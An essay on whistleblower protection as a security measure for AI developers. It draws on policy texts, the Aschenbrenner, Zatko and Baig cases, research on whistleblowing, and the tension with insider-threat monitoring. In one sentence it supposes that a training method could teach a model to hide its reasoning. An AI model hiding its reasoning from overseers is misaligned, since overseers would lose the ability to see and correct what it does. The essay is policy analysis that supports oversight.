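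HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* links whistleblower protection and coordinated disclosure more closely. HackerOne argues that coordinated disclosure reinforces a culture of openness and accountability, which it considers essential to secure AI development. It sells disclosure services, so it has a commercial reason to say this. A company could also run a generous bug bounty while punishing employees who complain.

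In California, Bommasani and colleagues group whistleblower protections with outside evaluations and published information as ways to make the AI industry more transparent. They note that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, and they want more information on subjects including security. On this view, whistleblowers contribute to security indirectly, by making it harder for a company to neglect its defences unnoticed. Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any particular bill.

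The U.S. Senate's AI whistleblower bill, S. 1792, directly links whistleblower protection to security by protecting reports of security lapses. It calls such a lapse an "AI security vulnerability", which may cause confusion because another bill uses nearly the same term more narrowly. That bill, U.S. Senate (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July, applies the term to a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit, for example by poisoning its training data or extracting the model. The contractors' accounts clearly fit the definition in S. 1792 but may not fit the one in the July bill, because the weakness is in the company's access controls rather than in the AI system.

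### The argument in five claims

None of these texts sets out the whole argument for treating whistleblower protection as a security measure. It needs five claims to be true:

1. Some security failures are visible only from inside the company.
2. Developers sometimes have reasons to conceal these failures or postpone repairs.
3. Insiders report more when the law protects them.
4. Their reports lead to repairs.
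5. The repairs are worth more than the leaks and false alarms that protection may also bring.

If one of these claims is false, protecting whistleblowers could still be fair to workers, but it would do little for security.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken nothing about customers or partners. The public learned of the breach 15 months later, from two anonymous sources.

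Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under control. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He said colleagues and some of the leadership mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

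OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company accused him of leaking, though it was unclear what he had leaked. Aschenbrenner says it was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. By his account, OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

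An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI had not responded when the newsletter Transformer asked a month earlier, according to the newsletter's article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. No court has examined the two accounts. There are other possible reasons for the dismissal. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Sam Altman during the board's attempt to remove Altman, and he admits that he was not always diplomatic.

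Outsiders could not have judged OpenAI's defences in 2023 because they did not know that someone had broken in. The executives may have had honest reasons for keeping quiet, but they decided both how serious the breach was and whether to tell anyone else.

The law would probably not have protected the memo at the time, because weak security at a private company broke no obvious rule. S. 1792 would cover the memo's subject but perhaps not its recipients. Inside a company, the bill would protect reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who has the authority to act. OpenAI could argue that an outside director oversees the company rather than working for it. Congress could fix this by adding directors to the list. With that change, Aschenbrenner's account would support a strong claim, because a memo that led OpenAI to dismiss him rather than warn him would plainly be a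 contributing factor.

### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

In July 2020, intruders took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other prominent people. Four months later, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker and former government researcher, to run its security. It dismissed him in January 2022. That summer he filed a complaint with federal authorities, which became public in August. He alleged that about half of the employees had access to sensitive live systems and data, and that Twitter had misled its regulators about its security. He also said that some staff could earn $10 million bonuses for increasing the number of daily users, while the company neglected spam and fake accounts.

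Twitter replied that it had dismissed him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and that he was spreading a false narrative, according to Good Morning America. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Twitter whistleblower Peiter Zatko* reports that his lawyers denied he had performed poorly.

In September 2022, Zatko told a Senate committee that Twitter had "at least one agent" of China's intelligence service on its payroll and had knowingly let India place agents there, according to AP (2022). A month earlier, a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which made his claims plausible. If Zatko was right, the threat came from Twitter's own staff, and only someone inside the company could have reported it.

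Repairs that resulted from his complaint are hard to find. The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* describes a settlement over Twitter's use of people's contact details, but that was in May 2022, before the complaint. Elon Musk bought the company that October and replaced its management, so any later changes in its security could have had several causes.

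### Attaullah Baig at WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that hackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day in 2022 and that as many as 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts by 2024 (Schneier, 2025, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*). He also said that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' data without leaving a record. This allegation resembles the case of the exposed weights, but it involves users' data instead of a model.

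According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Baig says Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had gone to the SEC. Meta said it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims distorted his colleagues' work.

A federal judge dismissed his suit in March 2026 but let him try again. The judge found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity matters (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026), and that his security reports did not relate to internal accounting controls (Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*). The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure. Meta has since asked the court to dismiss the fourth version of his complaint permanently,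 arguing that he still has not shown that the managers responsible knew of his reports (Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). No decision on that request is known.

The ruling is a warning to security staff at listed AI companies. An engineer who finds exposed model weights and wants to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, as Baig did, should say which statement to investors the exposure makes false.

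### Why a developer might postpone a repair

These three cases are not a representative sample, because each became public through a dispute. The companies also contest much of what the three men say. The cases are still good evidence that some weaknesses are visible only from inside a company. For example, nobody outside Twitter or WhatsApp could have counted the employees with access to users' data.

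The claim that developers have reasons to delay repairs is more debatable for model weights than for users' data. A developer has a strong interest in guarding its weights because they are its most valuable property, but it would not bear all the harm a thief could do with them.

Suppose that, before a launch, a developer's system has a weakness with a 2% chance of leading to a theft, and that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $5 billion. The developer's expected loss is $20 million, and the total expected loss is $120 million. If repairing the weakness first would delay the launch at a cost of $50 million, the developer would save money by launching before the repair, even though the total expected loss is more than twice the cost of the delay. These figures are invented, but a developer could make this calculation honestly and still leave the public at risk.

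### Whether protection brings more reports

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields, and left a field blank if the evidence was poor. Their results are therefore often ranges.

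Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 from reporting. At least 12 doubted anyone would act on their reports, and at least 14 worried about social consequences, such as losing colleagues' respect. At least 26 seemed to have a moral motive, while only eight had a financial one.

Judging by these numbers, protection would remove one important obstacle but leave others in place. It would do little for an employee who expects officials to ignore a report. The study cannot show how many more people would come forward under a better law, because everyone in it did come forward. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that famous cases may be unusual. For example, only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

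Better evidence that protection matters comes from workplace safety. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints with the federal government after American states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This supports the general idea that people report more when they have less to lose, although the states did not change whistleblower law. AI engineers may respond less, because unemployment benefits are trivial compared with the shares and career that many of them would risk.

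Money can also encourage reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where employees can often earn a reward for exposing false bills to the government, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many of them reported without effective protection, as those in Beri and Baker's sample did, so protection is not always necessary, but it matters most for people who are less brave or have more to lose.

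### Whether reports lead to repairs

Dyck and his colleagues found that employees revealed 17% of the fraud cases, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each revealed 13%. Employees were therefore an important source, but others revealed most of the cases. These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, and they do not show whether exposing a fraud prevents later ones.

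The evidence that reports improve a company comes mainly from the study of nearly two million internal reports that AIWI cites. For that study, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained the records from a supplier of reporting systems and compared companies that used the systems heavily with companies that did not. In an early summary of their results, a company whose use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Good management could still explain both the reports and the better results.

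Beri and Baker studied only whistleblowers whose reports had some success, so their cases cannot settle the question either. Their data do show that whistleblowers often have to report more than once. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 25 of the 30 made their last report to an outsider. A law that protects only a first report to a manager would have left many of them unprotected.

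Reports seem more likely to work when somebody can require a fix. At Twitter, for example, Musk wanted staff to give outside writers access to internal records after he bought the company. Longtime security employees stepped in because they feared this would expose users' private information and breach a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, according to the agency's letter in Techdirt's *FTC Reveals That Twitter’s Old Security Team Prevented Elon From Violating FTC*. The writers had to work through employees instead of using the systems themselves. The security staff could point to a binding rule, which Aschenbrenner could not do when he complained about OpenAI.

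### How far evidence from finance applies to AI

Most of this research concerns fraud, but the proof of both fraud and poor AI security is in internal records that outsiders cannot see. It is therefore reasonable to expect employees to be a major source of information about both.

The results on repair are harder to apply to AI. Fraud is illegal and leaves a money trail, and a court can return some of what the victims lost. A developer with badly guarded weights may have broken no law, and nobody can retrieve a stolen copy. A report about weights therefore has to arrive before the harm, while a report of fraud can be useful years later. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That is fairly quick for accounting fraud but far too slow for an AI model, which may be replaced by a newer one within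 months.

AI workers also work in a small industry where people know one another, which Beri and Baker expect to make the social consequences of reporting worse. But skilled researchers can often find another job quickly, at least if other developers do not regard them as disloyal. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger. The research gives good reason to think that protection would lead to more reports about AI, but much less basis for predicting how many would prevent a disaster.

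### What a report has to achieve

Reporting a security weakness to an official creates some risk, because one more office then knows about it. Suppose a weakness has a 2% chance of causing a theft if it isn't repaired, and reporting it adds a 0.1% chance of a theft through a leak. If officials always got the weakness repaired, the report would remove about 20 times as much risk as it added. If they got it repaired only one time in 20, the benefit and the risk would be equal, and below that rate the report would make theft more likely.

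Whistleblower protection improves security only if the people who receive reports can act on them and keep them secret. Secrecy matters more when a report contains dangerous technical detail, and leaving out the method of attack would lower the risk considerably.

False alarms are a smaller problem because a specialist can usually check a claim about access to weights in a few days. Even nine mistaken reports for every correct one would do very little damage compared with the theft of a model. A mistaken report can do more damage if officials delay a launch because of it or if the accusation becomes public. Officials can limit that damage by investigating in private and asking the company to explain before they act.

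### The conflict with insider-threat programmes

AI developers need insider-threat programmes to identify staff who might steal from them or sabotage their work. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The EU's code calls for signatories to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and conduct "periodic personnel integrity testing".

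A whistleblower can look like a thief, because both may open files they do not usually need, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. An insider-threat programme may also treat resentment of managers as a warning sign, and most people who report their managers are unhappy with them.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration began monitoring several of its scientists because it suspected them of leaking companies' confidential information about medical devices. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe devices. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the monitoring software recorded their keystrokes and captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists, producing more than 80,000 pages. The agency had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, but it ended up reading the scientists' complaints about its own conduct.

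Aschenbrenner says OpenAI went through all of his digital records before dismissing him and found the shared document that way. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over how they had handled sensitive information. The public facts do not show that OpenAI used a search for leaks as a pretext in either case. But an employee who reads about these cases may conclude that contacting any outsider is dangerous, even one the law allows them to tell.

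A developer can reduce the conflict by designing its monitoring around what thieves need and whistleblowers do not.

| What the monitoring detects | Why a thief might do it | Why a whistleblower might do it | A safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large outgoing transfer | To take the weights | No good reason; a report does not need them | Block it automatically and investigate |
| Unusual searches of logs or messages | To find a way in | To find evidence | Let staff preserve records without copying them |
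| Contact with an outside body | To sell secrets | To report to an official or get legal advice | Do not monitor messages to listed authorities and lawyers |
| Complaints about managers | Resentment may come before a theft | To use the company's own procedure | Keep complaints out of assessments of who is a threat |

File size distinguishes theft of model weights from whistleblowing fairly well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A written report of a few pages takes up less than a megabyte, which is at least two million times smaller. A limit on large transfers would therefore stop the theft without affecting the report. It would not stop someone from stealing a training method that fits on one page, so companies will still want to investigate some small transfers.

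A system for preserving records inside the company would help whistleblowers provide evidence. When an employee marked a log entry, the system would save a copy that managers could not delete and give the employee a receipt containing a hash, the kind of code Anthropic uses to show that its records of software flaws have not changed. The employee could then give the receipt to California's Attorney General, whose staff could demand the record and use the hash to check that it was the original.

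The people who investigate alerts should not report to managers whom an employee might be accusing, and they should record the date and reason for every search of someone's files. If OpenAI had such a record for Aschenbrenner, the company could show whether a suspected leak or his memo to the board prompted the search. Such records would protect an honest company as well as the employee.

Integrity tests should also have limits. A company might test its staff by having someone pose as a stranger offering money for secrets. It should not have anyone pose as a regulator, a journalist or a whistleblower hotline operator, because employees would then have good reason to distrust the real ones.

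The U.S. government has accepted the basic principle for its own secrets. The 2011 executive order that set up its insider-threat programmes bars them from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. California could add the same rule to SB 53 to protect people who use the law's anonymous channel. A thief might try to exploit the rule by pretending to write to a lawyer, so companies should still be able to block large files and anything that contains model weights.

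### Whether officials know enough to act

Critics can fairly object that protected reports are useless if the officials who read them do not understand AI. Senator Grassley, who introduced S. 1792, has called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry, as Princeton CITP notes. Employees can explain AI to officials, but when the company gives a different explanation, someone in government has to judge which is correct.

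Some reports take little expertise to assess. An official can see that a company promised a test in its safety framework and has no record of running it. Checking whether contractors' accounts can copy the model weights requires a competent security specialist but not an expert in AI. But few people outside the leading developers could assess a report that a new training method is teaching a model to hide its reasoning.

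Beri and Baker recommend giving an office that handles AI whistleblower reports enough staff and money from the start. They note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and that, according to critics, only 30 to 50 staff sort them. That would be roughly 500 to 830 tips per person, or two or three every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might take weeks to investigate. Beri and Baker also recommend that the office advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen is a violation.

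The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and urged it to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government salaries and recruits them directly from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. American states can't easily recruit this way on their own. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states draw on federal AI institutions' expertise when they evaluate risks. Those institutions' specialists could also help assess whistleblowers' reports.

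The objection is a stronger argument for hiring experts than against protecting employees. An official who cannot assess a technical claim can still ask the company to answer it in writing, which may bring the problem to the attention of its senior executives. But a state that encourages reports and never employs anyone who can act on them risks leaks with little chance of getting the problems fixed.

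### Audits and incident reports as alternatives

Another objection is that governments should not have to depend on an employee's courage. Auditors visit every company, including those where nobody complains, and a duty to report incidents applies whether or not anyone wants to speak up. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events involving models already in use, like those for medical complications and equipment failures, partly because officials could compare reports and notice patterns that no single company would see.

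Lawmakers have started to build incident-reporting systems. Signatories of the EU's code must track and report serious incidents, with an analysis of the cause. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026) would give the government 180 days from enactment to decide which models and companies must report.

A duty to report would have worked better than whistleblower protection for the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. The executives already knew what had happened, and a clear rule could have required them to tell the authorities within days, without any employee having to risk their career by reporting it.

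With the exposed weights, however, there is no incident to report until someone copies them. Incident reports also depend on the company being honest about what it knows. An auditor might find the contractors' accounts, but only if the audit covered them and took place while they were open.

Experience at Twitter and Meta suggests that audits are not enough. Before Zatko and Baig made their allegations, the FTC had ordered both companies to submit to regular outside assessments, which covered security at Twitter and privacy practices at Meta. These assessments did not make clear to the public whether the allegations were accurate. If they were, years of assessments had failed to correct serious weaknesses, though the assessors may have done their job if the two men exaggerated.

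Audits and whistleblowing can make each other more useful. An employee can tell an auditor which system to examine, and an auditor can confirm a claim that the employee could not prove without copying files. A duty to report incidents also helps employees, because they can report a company that breaks it. AIWI warns, however, that S. 1792 might not protect evaluators whom a developer contracts to test its models.

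Auditors could also make it safer for employees to talk by choosing some interviewees at random. If an auditor privately interviewed 40 members of a 200-person department, the engineer with the exposed weights would have a one in five chance of being interviewed. The engineer would not have had to volunteer, and managers who later learned that the auditor knew about the accounts would have 40 people to suspect.
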